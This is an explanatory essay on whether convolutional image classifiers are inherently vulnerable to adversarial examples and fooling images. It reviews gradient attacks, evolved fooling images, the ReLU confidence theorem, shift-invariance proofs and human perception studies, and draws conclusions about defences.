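# Is the adversarial vulnerability of convolutional networks inherent to their architecture, and what follows for defences?

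## What adversarial examples are and what the claim about convolution says

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus", with a score that people usually read as its confidence. These networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, when one named AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16%, against 26% for the next best entry. An attacker can make such a network return a wrong label by making small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph's pixels, even though the two versions look the same to a person. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. A related fault is that networks assign some patterns with no recognisable object, called fooling images, to a class with high confidence.

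One explanation is that convolution, the operation that gives these networks their name, causes both faults. If that is right, a defence built around the network seems bound to fail, because an attacker can still exploit the convolution inside the network.

### Convolution, pooling and shift invariance

A computer represents a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries. In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind of network layer, each unit multiplies every entry by a separate weight and adds up the products, so one unit needs 150,528 weights.

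A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights, arranged in a small grid called a filter, usually between 3 and 11 pixels across. The layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and records the sum. It then slides the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the image. The recorded sums form a feature map, whose values are large wherever the image resembles the filter. A 3 × 3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, and the layer uses the same 27 at every position. Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, trace this design to an assumption that images have much the same statistics everywhere, so a filter that finds edges in one corner should be useful everywhere else.

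The network usually pools between convolutional layers, replacing each small block of a feature map with the block's average or maximum. This shrinks the map and makes small displacements matter less. Some networks finish with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over the whole image.

A one-dimensional example shows what global pooling does. Suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0 0 5 0 0 0, and a filter two pixels wide has weights 1 and 2. Sliding the filter along the row, wrapping round at the end, gives the feature map 0 10 5 0 0 0, whose average is 2.5. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the map also shifts one place, to 0 0 10 5 0 0, and its average is still 2.5. A classifier that receives only such averages must return the same output wherever the bright pixel is. This property, called shift invariance, is useful because a photograph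 of a cat should get the same label whether the cat is on the left or the right.

Real networks are only partly shift-invariant. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) list among the reasons padding (filler values around the border, where the toy example wrapped round) and stride (the filter skips positions). They describe ResNet and VGG, two widely used designs, as somewhat shift-invariant and AlexNet as much less so.

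### Budgets, access and accuracy

A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to an image x, whose correct label is y. By the usual definition, given by Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y but f(x′) ≠ y, and the perturbation δ is small enough that the two images look alike. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance.

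The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. One change can be smaller than another in one norm and larger in the other. An ordinary 8-bit image, scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), stores values in steps of 1/255, about 0.004. Changing all 150,528 values by one step has an ℓ∞ size of 0.004 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.5, and nobody would notice it. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of only 1, yet it can leave a visible dot. Both norms only approximate how visible a change is to people, but they are good enough when ε is small.

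What the attacker knows also matters. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and any defence, and can compute gradients through all of it. In the "black-box" setting, the attacker lacks the weights and has to work from the network's outputs or a substitute model.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the budget. A better attack would lower this figure, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

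### The discovery, and why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them that name. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label they had chosen. For every network and every image they tried, the search found a change that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". Many of the altered images were also misclassified by other networks, including some trained on different data.

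AlexNet is convolutional, but the detailed results in that paper come from six models without convolutional layers, tested on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The six were three linear classifiers, two small networks with two hidden layers each, and an autoencoder with a classifier on top. An average change of 0.062 per pixel value was enough to reduce one of the linear classifiers to 0% accuracy, and 0.058 was enough for one of the two-layer networks. Random noise did far less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits barely legible to a person, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

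*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The paper's argument begins with a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, adds a constant, and answers "class A" if the total is positive. An attacker who changes pixel value i by δᵢ changes the total by the sum of all the wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, so each product can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum everywhere at once by moving every pixel value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. (To push the total down, reverse all the signs.) The total then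 moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = n × ε × (average absolute weight).

The budget ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, but the possible effect on the output grows with the number of values, n. For the 224 × 224 × 3 image and a budget of one brightness step (ε = 1/255), n × ε = 150,528 / 255, or about 590. The attacker can therefore move the output by about 590 times the average absolute weight.

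If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, the attack moves the total by 5.9. For a classifier that turns its total into a probability with the standard logistic function, this can lower an image's total from 3 to −2.9, reducing the confidence in class A from 95% to 5%. If each pixel instead changes by the same amount but with a sign chosen by coin toss, about half of the products raise the total and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The total typically moves by √n × ε × 0.01, or about 0.015, and the classifier's confidence barely changes. The attack therefore moves the total √n times as far, which here is 388 times. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, report a theorem with the same scaling for linear and quadratic classifiers, whose average robustness to random perturbations exceeds their robustness to worst-case ones by a factor proportional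 to √n.

The 0.01 is an invented weight, and the result leans on it. If the average weight shrank in proportion as images grew, the product would not grow at all, so the calculation shows how fragility can arise from many inputs and leaves open how much of it a given trained network has. But there is no filter in it anywhere, no weight sharing and no pooling. A plain weighted sum with enough inputs has adversarial examples too. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied the attack to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. (The budget there was 0.25, which is easy to see, though people can still read the digits.)

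### From the linear case to real networks

For inputs very close to a given image, a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum. The gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each pixel value changes, takes the place of the weights. Training already requires software that computes gradients with respect to the weights, and the same software can compute them with respect to the pixels with little computation, which is why access to the model is so useful to an attacker.

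The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the linear attack carried over directly. It takes the training loss J, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases it:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ).

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

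A single step is fast but imprecise, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stress that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the accumulated change whenever it exceeds the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on the same principle, and "projected" refers to the return to the allowed region after each step.

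Early FGSM results allow a loose comparison between models with and without convolution. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, FGSM fooled a linear classifier on 99.9% of test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fooled a convolutional network on 87.15% with a budget of 0.1. The datasets, budgets and scaling of the pixel values all differ, so the results don't show which design is more vulnerable, but they do show that removing convolution does not eliminate the vulnerability.

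### The argument from convolution

Laid out in steps, the argument against defences is short:

1. Adversarial examples and fooling images come from the convolutional design.
2. An add-on defence, such as a detector or an input filter placed around a trained network, leaves the convolution in place.
3. So an attacker with model access can always get around the defence.

The claim about add-ons is true more or less by definition, because an add-on defence leaves the network's weights unchanged. But it does not follow that an attack can "always" succeed. The attacker now has to find an input that both fools the network and gets past the detector, and there may be no such input even though the network alone can still be fooled.

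Qin and colleagues built a system that can detect an attack even when the attack fools the classifier. Their detector takes the network's internal description of the class it has predicted, reconstructs an image from it, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is too far from the input. On MNIST, ordinary targeted PGD attacks fooled the network 86% of the time, and the detector caught all of those successes. The team then wrote an adaptive attack, which includes the defence in what it optimises against, to seek both a wrong label and a close reconstruction. Meeting both conditions was harder, so the attack fooled the classifier less often than before, but some of the resulting images still got through undetected. To judge whether attackers always succeed in the end, we need to look at the record of broken defences and at what mathematicians can prove, because we can't infer the answer from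 the architecture.

Outright statements that convolution causes adversarial vulnerability are hard to find. Hoffer and colleagues come close, writing that convolutional networks have issues that "stem from their structure and priors they impose". Their experiments, however, show a network responding too little to a small change that carries information, whereas an adversarial example makes a network respond too much to a small change that carries none. They hid the correct label inside CIFAR-10 images as a faint signal, for instance in the value of one pixel or in the average brightness, and trained models on the result. A convolutional ResNet stayed at 84.9% accuracy, as if the signal were absent, while much simpler models picked it up and in most cases scored 100%. Both failings may have roots in the architecture, but evidence that the first does is not evidence that adversarial vulnerability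 does.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has promoted an alternative called the capsule network, whose units report a feature's pose (its position and orientation, for example) as well as its presence. Qin and colleagues, including Hinton, suggest that capsule networks use features closer to those people use and so might address the central problem. They also cite his earlier finding that capsule networks resist simple attacks better than convolutional networks do, but concede that the advantage does not hold for all attacks. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Michels and colleagues found capsule networks as easy to fool as convolutional ones. François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, does not single out convolution. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras Blog, he treats adversarial examples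 as a sign that deep-learning models in general do not understand their inputs.

Singla and colleagues offer the clearest support for the premise, arguing that shift invariance can reduce robustness. But they call it "one cause", which is a much weaker claim than the argument requires.

Goodfellow and colleagues instead blame linear behaviour in high dimensions, and note that linear classifiers have the same problem. They call criticism of deep networks for this vulnerability "somewhat misguided", because deep networks, unlike shallow linear models, can at least represent functions that resist adversarial perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point to input size as a cause in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), which Singla and colleagues summarise as evidence that a network's gradients grow with the square root of the number of input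 dimensions.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

The claim that adversarial vulnerability is inherent to convolutional networks can mean any of three things, and evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

They may mean that the vulnerability is unavoidable, whatever the network's weights. But a network that answers "cat" to every image never changes its answer and so has no adversarial examples. The claim therefore has to be that no *accurate* convolutional network is robust. Only a proof could establish that for a given task and perturbation budget, and a single accurate, robust convolutional network would refute it. Goodfellow and colleagues offer a general reason to doubt the claim, the universal approximation theorem, by which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including a robust one. The theorem does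 not carry over unchanged to a network with built-in shift invariance, which cannot give different labels to an image and its shifted copy, so convolutional networks need a separate analysis.

A weaker claim is that convolution makes networks more vulnerable than some other design would. Testing this requires comparing designs with the data, training and attack held fixed. The result may well depend on which alternative is chosen. A convolutional network could be more vulnerable than a fully connected one on small images and still be the better choice on large ones, where clean accuracy also matters.

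Or they may mean only that the weakness is typical, in that ordinary training produces it. Ordinary training optimises for correct answers on the training images and, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, not for resistance to attack. If that fully explains the weakness, the same architecture with the same number of weights could be robust if trained differently. Bastounis and colleagues write that experiments suggest the vulnerability is present in all convolutional networks and for almost any image. That is strong evidence that the weakness is typical, but it does not show that convolution produces it, since linear classifiers are also vulnerable and are not convolutional.

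The remedy depends on which of these meanings applies. If the fault is unavoidable, the remedy is to give up convolution, at least where attackers matter. If convolution only makes the fault worse, a designer can use less of it, and if the fault is typical, the place to start is the training.

Whether convolution is to blame matters much less for add-on defences. An add-on such as a detector leaves the network's weights unchanged, so any fault that ordinary training put into them remains. An attacker with access to the model can compute gradients through the network, and these are equally useful whether the fragility came from shared filters, near-linear behaviour or the number of pixels. The pessimistic conclusion about defences could therefore be true even if convolution contributes nothing to the vulnerability, and one could make the same argument against an add-on to a fully connected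 network.

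## Fooling images: the experiments and their explanations

A fooling image, unlike an adversarial example, can start from random noise instead of a photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named these images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They had hoped to evolve pictures that people, as well as the network, would recognise, and produced fooling images unintentionally.

The experiments mainly used two convolutional networks. One was a ready-made copy of AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, with an error rate of 42.6%. The other was LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, with an error rate of 0.94%.

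### Evolving pictures that a network accepts

The team used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves images by random change and selection. For each class, the algorithm stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored one for any class in which it receives higher confidence. The search uses only the network's outputs, so an attacker without the weights could run it.

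The images came in two encodings. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts as random noise and mutates independently, so the results look like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small formula-like network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The network combines functions such as sines and Gaussians, which produce symmetry and repetition. Users of the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this encoding.

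| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was much harder to fool with static, though the search still found images for 45 classes that scored at least 99%. Patterned images fooled it far more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.11%. This is close to the 86.7% that AlexNet gave to real photographs it classified correctly, so a confidence threshold that rejected most of the patterns would also reject many of those photographs.

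The team also tried gradient ascent, which is the gradient attack with no limit on the perturbation and no photograph to stay close to. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, it produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

Many of the patterned images also fooled networks they had not been evolved on. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one or the other, although both were at least 99% confident on only 6.1%. Agreement between different architectures was lower. AlexNet matched GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's on 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would match about 0.1% of the time. Averaging the confidence of three networks didn't prevent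 fooling either. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images for 231 classes with an average confidence of at least 90%.

### An extra class for fooling images

An obvious fix is to train the network to recognise fooling images as a separate class. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling images" class to the training set, filled it with patterned images evolved against the first network, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They then ran the evolutionary search again, this time against the second network.

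Retraining on fooling images failed to fix the problem on MNIST. The team began with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 each round, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set for the fifteenth network. Median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth.

On ImageNet, retraining with fooling images helped a good deal. With 9,000 of them in a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on the original validation images stayed at 42.6%.

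The authors suspect that the patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To check what the retrained network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class. So the network had learned to spot a style of picture, whether or not the picture showed anything. The new attacks used that same style, so the fall to 11.7% is weak evidence about how the network would handle static or images made by gradient ascent.

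This was an early test of repairing a network after it had been fooled, and a fair one, because the attack was run again on the repaired network. Each round trained a new network, which allowed more changes than a strictly add-on defence would. Even so, training on examples of past attacks gave LeNet almost no protection against the next one.

### Why a meaningless image gets a high score

Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that fooling images arise because these networks are discriminative models. A discriminative model learns p(y|X), the probability of each label y given an image X, but not p(X), the probability of the image itself. Training sets the boundaries between classes to separate the training photographs, but those boundaries divide the whole space of possible images, almost all of which show nothing recognisable. The region labelled "starfish" may be far larger than the part of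 it that contains photographs of starfish. An image in that region but far from any boundary can therefore receive high confidence without resembling a starfish.

A generative model, which learns the joint probability p(y, X), would also give p(X), the probability of the image itself, so a system could lower its confidence in improbable images. The team could not test this in 2014 because generative models did not yet scale to ImageNet. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cite two later studies with discouraging results, in which generative models gave high probability to images of a different kind from their training data.

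Any model that divides the whole input space among its classes has the same problem, even one that splits a plane with a straight line. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on filters, weight sharing or pooling.

One of the team's findings might still involve convolution. Many of the patterned images repeat an element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the networks' confidence slightly. The team infers that the networks rely more on small and middle-sized features than on an object's overall structure. Shared filters could contribute to that, because a filter responds to every copy of its pattern and pooling can combine the responses. But every network in the study was convolutional, so the results cannot separate the effect of convolution from the effect of learning p(y|X).

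*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a March 2015 blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, describes a control experiment without convolution. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier on them, with one weight for each pairing of a pixel value and a class, 12.3 million in all. To raise the score for "goldfish", he just added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image, which worked on both photographs and random noise.

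The strength of the effect depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. With a weak penalty, the altered photographs looked virtually the same as the originals, but the classifier assigned them to the wrong class with 100% confidence. A strong penalty made the classifier harder to fool but lowered its accuracy to 1.6%, compared with 3.0% for the best version. Fooling images, like adversarial examples, therefore do not require convolution. Karpathy's demonstration doesn't show whether convolution makes fooling easier, because AlexNet is much more accurate, labelling more than half of its test images correctly, and because he gives examples rather than a success rate.

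### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues turned the idea of large confident regions into a theorem. It concerns networks built with the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, t): it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Such a network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function,

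confidence in class k = e^(score of k) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes).

With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50% confidence, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

Consider an invented network for "images" of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with two hidden units and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score of A = 2h₁, score of B = h₂.

For the image (0.5, 0.3), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.2, so the network answers B with 55% confidence, which is little better than a coin toss. Now multiply both pixels by a factor α and let α grow. Once α exceeds 1.25, h₁ becomes positive, and A's lead over B is

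2(0.8α − 1) − 0.2α = 1.4α − 2.

At α = 2 the lead is 0.8 and the network classifies the input as A with 69% confidence. At α = 5 the lead is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, and at α = 10 the lead is 12 and the confidence is 99.9994%. The input has moved farther from the origin but has not otherwise become more like class A.

The proof generalises this example. Each combination of on and off ReLUs corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, within which every class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. These regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many of them, a ray from the origin must eventually stay in one, where each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class with the highest rate increases its lead over the others without limit, and its confidence approaches 1.

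The argument fails if two classes tie for the highest rate. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which rules out ties in all but a negligible set of directions. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak for a normally trained network.

The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers (residual layers add a layer's input back to its output), with max or average pooling and with ReLU or "leaky" ReLU units. The proof treats a convolutional layer as a special case of a fully connected one. The theorem also covers Karpathy's linear classifier, which is the case with a single region. The paper calls the fault "an inherent problem of the neural network architecture", and here "inherent" means unavoidable, or very nearly so. But the fault lies in the architecture being piecewise linear, so the theorem would still hold if fully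 connected layers replaced the convolutional ones.

They prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, an older design that scores an input by its closeness to stored training points. When an input is far from all of these points, every score approaches 0, so the confidence spreads evenly over the classes.

The theorem also implies that rescaling the softmax or rejecting low-confidence answers cannot catch these inputs, because both methods use only the network's output, which is itself wrong.

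The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. In the two-pixel example, α = 2 already takes the first pixel to 1, the brightest value possible, so no valid image along that ray gets more than 69%. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and ran experiments to find out what happens inside the valid range.

They used LeNet for MNIST and ResNets for three sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence. For ordinarily trained networks, the median factor was between 1.5 and 28.1, depending on the dataset. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Ordinary training had left regions of high confidence within that range, where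 the theorem did not require any.

Training could remove many fooling images. The simplest version added smoothed noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers to them. For CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on new noise images from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. But when the team used projected gradient descent to search near each noise image for the most confident answer, the average rose to 98.5%. Much as with LeNet's extra class, the training had covered the examples but not the nearby images an attacker could find.

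The second version ran that search during training and penalised the worst image it found. The average confidence under attack fell to 11.2% in a test that used 200 search steps, whereas training used 40. The error rate on ordinary test images was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% before. The convolutional architecture was the same throughout, so high confidence on noise within the valid range is typical of ordinary training but not an unavoidable result of convolution.

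The improvement had limits. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 stayed at 76.4%. On SVHN, the network was still more than 95% confident about half of the rescaled noise images. The team tested the method on noise, photographs and adversarial examples, but not on patterns evolved against the retrained network, so it is hard to say how the method would have done against the search that defeated LeNet.

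### What people see in fooling images

The explanations so far assume that fooling images are meaningless. Zhou and Firestone questioned this assumption in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments and asked most of them to guess which label a machine had given to an image.

In the first experiment, participants saw 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen's team had evolved to fool AlexNet. Each came with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images. When the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, 91% of participants still beat chance. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% did, as did 90% when the question was "What is this?" Even for eight images of static, 81% of participants matched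 images to labels better than chance.

One proposed explanation is that people can see that an image looks like a bagel without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick whichever label fits best. On this view, part of the strangeness comes from the forced choice. That may be right about the labels, but it doesn't explain the 99% confidence. LeNet's extra class also gave it a way to reject fooling images, and new ones still got past it.

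Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how agreement was measured in these results. In the 48-label experiments, a participant who matched AlexNet on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched on one. They calculated that a blindfolded group would show 45% agreement by this method. The average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on a majority. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, plainly depicted their class, but agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48.

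They then ran five experiments of their own. In one, people chose among four labels for ten of the patterned images. When the other three labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When those labels shared some visible feature of the image (an orange curve could be a volcano, a missile or a table lamp), people picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People agreed with the network at chance level on the static images that Nguyen's team had evolved against LeNet and on new ones made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18.

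Zhou and Firestone's basic finding still holds, since people and networks do agree on their images more often than chance, but the criticism makes the overlap look modest. Some patterned images have a colour or texture from their class, which is enough to rule out bad alternatives but seldom enough to identify the right label. Much of the static contains nothing that people can use, yet networks still classify it confidently.

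Networks more recent than AlexNet can also be fooled. For their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues found 20 images that at least nine of ten networks classified with high confidence and mostly with the same label. The ten included ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet v2. People who chose among labels with similar features agreed with the networks less often than chance.

All ten networks were convolutional and dated from 2020 or earlier, so these results do not show how the classifiers and image-text models of 2025 and 2026 respond to meaningless images. The ReLU theorem does not apply to many recent models either, because their transformer layers multiply together quantities computed from the image, so their scores are not piecewise linear. The forced choice can remain, though, because an image-text model that has to divide its confidence among a list of captions will favour one even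 if none fits.

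## Proofs that convolution can reduce robustness

Linear classifiers have both faults, so convolution can't be the only cause of either. Convolution could still make a network more fragile, and Singla and colleagues proved that it does in one small case. Their proof concerns shift invariance more than the filters, and it starts with a linear classifier.

### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

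Consider a linear classifier that separates two classes of images, each written as a row of d pixel values, by comparing a weighted sum of those values with a threshold. The classifier must also give every shifted copy of a training image the same label as the original, where pixels pushed off one end of the row come back at the other.

By the paper's first theorem, such a classifier exists only if the classes differ in overall brightness, with every image in one class brighter on average than every image in the other. The theorem measures brightness by the DC component, a term borrowed from electrical engineering for the constant part of a signal:

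f_dc(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / √d.

An image's DC component is its mean brightness multiplied by √d. The largest possible margin is the gap between the closest DC components of the two classes, and the classifier that achieves it weights every pixel equally.

The proof averages the classifier's totals over all d shifted copies of an image. If every total is above the threshold, so is their average. Because the classifier is linear, this average equals its total for the average of the copies. That average image is a uniform grey, because each pixel value appears in each position exactly once across the copies. The classifier must therefore give the original image the same label as a uniform grey of the same mean brightness.

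For example, the rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) are different patterns, but averaging all shifts of either one gives the same grey row, (0, 0, 0, 0). A linear classifier therefore can't put all shifts of the first row in one class and all shifts of the second in the other, because it would have to put the grey row in both.

The averaging also explains the equal weights. If the weight vector w has length 1, the average total over all shifts of x is f_dc(w) × f_dc(x). The gap between the classes at their closest point can't exceed the gap between these averages, which is f_dc(w) times the difference in DC components. Because w has length 1, f_dc(w) is at most 1, and equals 1 only when every weight is 1/√d.

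### One white dot against one black dot

The paper applies the theorem to what may be the simplest task that produces adversarial examples. The task has two classes with one training image each. One image shows a white pixel (value 1) on a grey background (value 0), and the other shows a black pixel (value −1) in the same place.

Without shift invariance, the best linear classifier uses only the dot's pixel. The two images are 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the margin is 2 and each image is 1 away from the boundary. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to erase the dot, which leaves a plain grey image that a person would not call a white dot either.

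With shift invariance, the dot may be anywhere. The total for a white dot at position i is the weight wᵢ. By symmetry, the best threshold is 0, so every weight has to be positive. If the weight vector has length 1, the distance from that image to the boundary is also wᵢ. An attacker therefore needs the smallest change where the weight is smallest. Since d weights whose squares add up to 1 can't all be larger than 1/√d, the smallest distance to the boundary is at most 1/√d, and the margin is at most 2/√d.

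For a 28 × 28 image, the size of an MNIST digit, d = 784 and the distance falls from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. For a 224 × 224 image, it would fall to about 0.0045. The attack on the 28 × 28 image darkens every pixel by 1/784. These changes add up to −1, which cancels the dot's contribution, and any further darkening changes the label to "black". One brightness step of an 8-bit image is about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1, so each pixel changes by about a sixth of a step and the picture still shows a white dot.

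### From linear classifiers to very wide networks

A neural network isn't linear, so the first theorem doesn't cover it. The second theorem partly addresses this by covering infinitely wide networks. The wider a network's layers are, the less its weights need to change during training. In the limit, under suitable conditions, training gives the same result as kernel regression, which labels a new image by its similarity to the training images. The measure of similarity, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture and on how the starting weights are drawn.

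Singla's team compared the kernels of two small ReLU networks without biases, the constants normally added to a unit's weighted sum. One network is fully connected with a single hidden layer, and the other has a single convolutional layer followed by global average pooling. The training set is an image x with label +1 and its negative, −x, with label −1, as with the two dots.

With these two training images, the prediction for a new image z is proportional to its similarity to x minus its similarity to −x. In the fully connected network, most of the kernel's formula cancels, and the difference is

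2 × (z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ + … + z_dx_d).

This is a linear classifier with x as its weights, which for the dots means looking at the dot's own pixel. The convolutional kernel averages the same formula over every pairing of a patch of z with a patch of x, a patch being the window that a filter covers. The difference then becomes a positive multiple of

(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d).

Only the sum of each image's pixels remains, so the convolutional network classifies by total brightness. Each image is then at distance 1/√d from the network's decision boundary.

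The cancellation comes from the ReLU identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t. Without biases, a filter's response to a patch minus its response to the negative patch is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels. Average pooling then adds these sums over all positions, so each weight of the filter multiplies every pixel. In such a network, at any width, the score for x minus the score for −x therefore depends only on the total brightness of x.

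The theorem assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network with global average pooling and no biases, and two training images that are exact negatives of each other. It applies to the function with the smallest norm among those that fit both labels. The kernel defines this norm, which measures the function's size. The theorem also requires the matrix of similarities between the training images to be invertible, which here means that the pixels of x don't sum to zero.

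Singla and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of finite width on the dots and attacked them. A successful attack had to change the image by a length close to 1 for the fully connected network, but only about 1/√d for the shift-invariant one, so the result doesn't depend on infinite width. Two images of dots are much simpler than a set of photographs, though the team reports a similar pattern in networks trained on real data.

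### A shift-invariant rule that stays robust

These theorems describe the boundary that a particular kind of network reaches. They leave open whether a convolutional network could do better on the same task. It can, by a rule that is not in Singla and colleagues' paper but is easy to check:

answer "white" if max(x) + min(x) is positive, and "black" otherwise.

Shifting an image moves its brightest and darkest pixels without changing their values, so the rule is shift-invariant. A small convolutional network can compute it using two 1 × 1 filters, with weights 1 and −1, which produce the feature maps x and −x. Global max pooling reduces these to max(x) and max(−x) = −min(x). Subtracting the second from the first gives max(x) + min(x).

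The white-dot image scores 1 + 0 = 1. To bring the score down to 0, the attacker can dim the dot by a and darken one background pixel by b, with a + b = 1. The smallest such change is a = b = 1/2, which has length √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Changing more pixels doesn't help, because the score depends only on the brightest and darkest pixels. This length doesn't depend on the number of pixels, d.

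No shift-invariant rule can keep both classes more than 1/√2 from its boundary. A white dot at one position and a black dot at another are √2 apart, and a rule that classifies both correctly must have a boundary between them, so at least one of the two images is within 1/√2 of that boundary.

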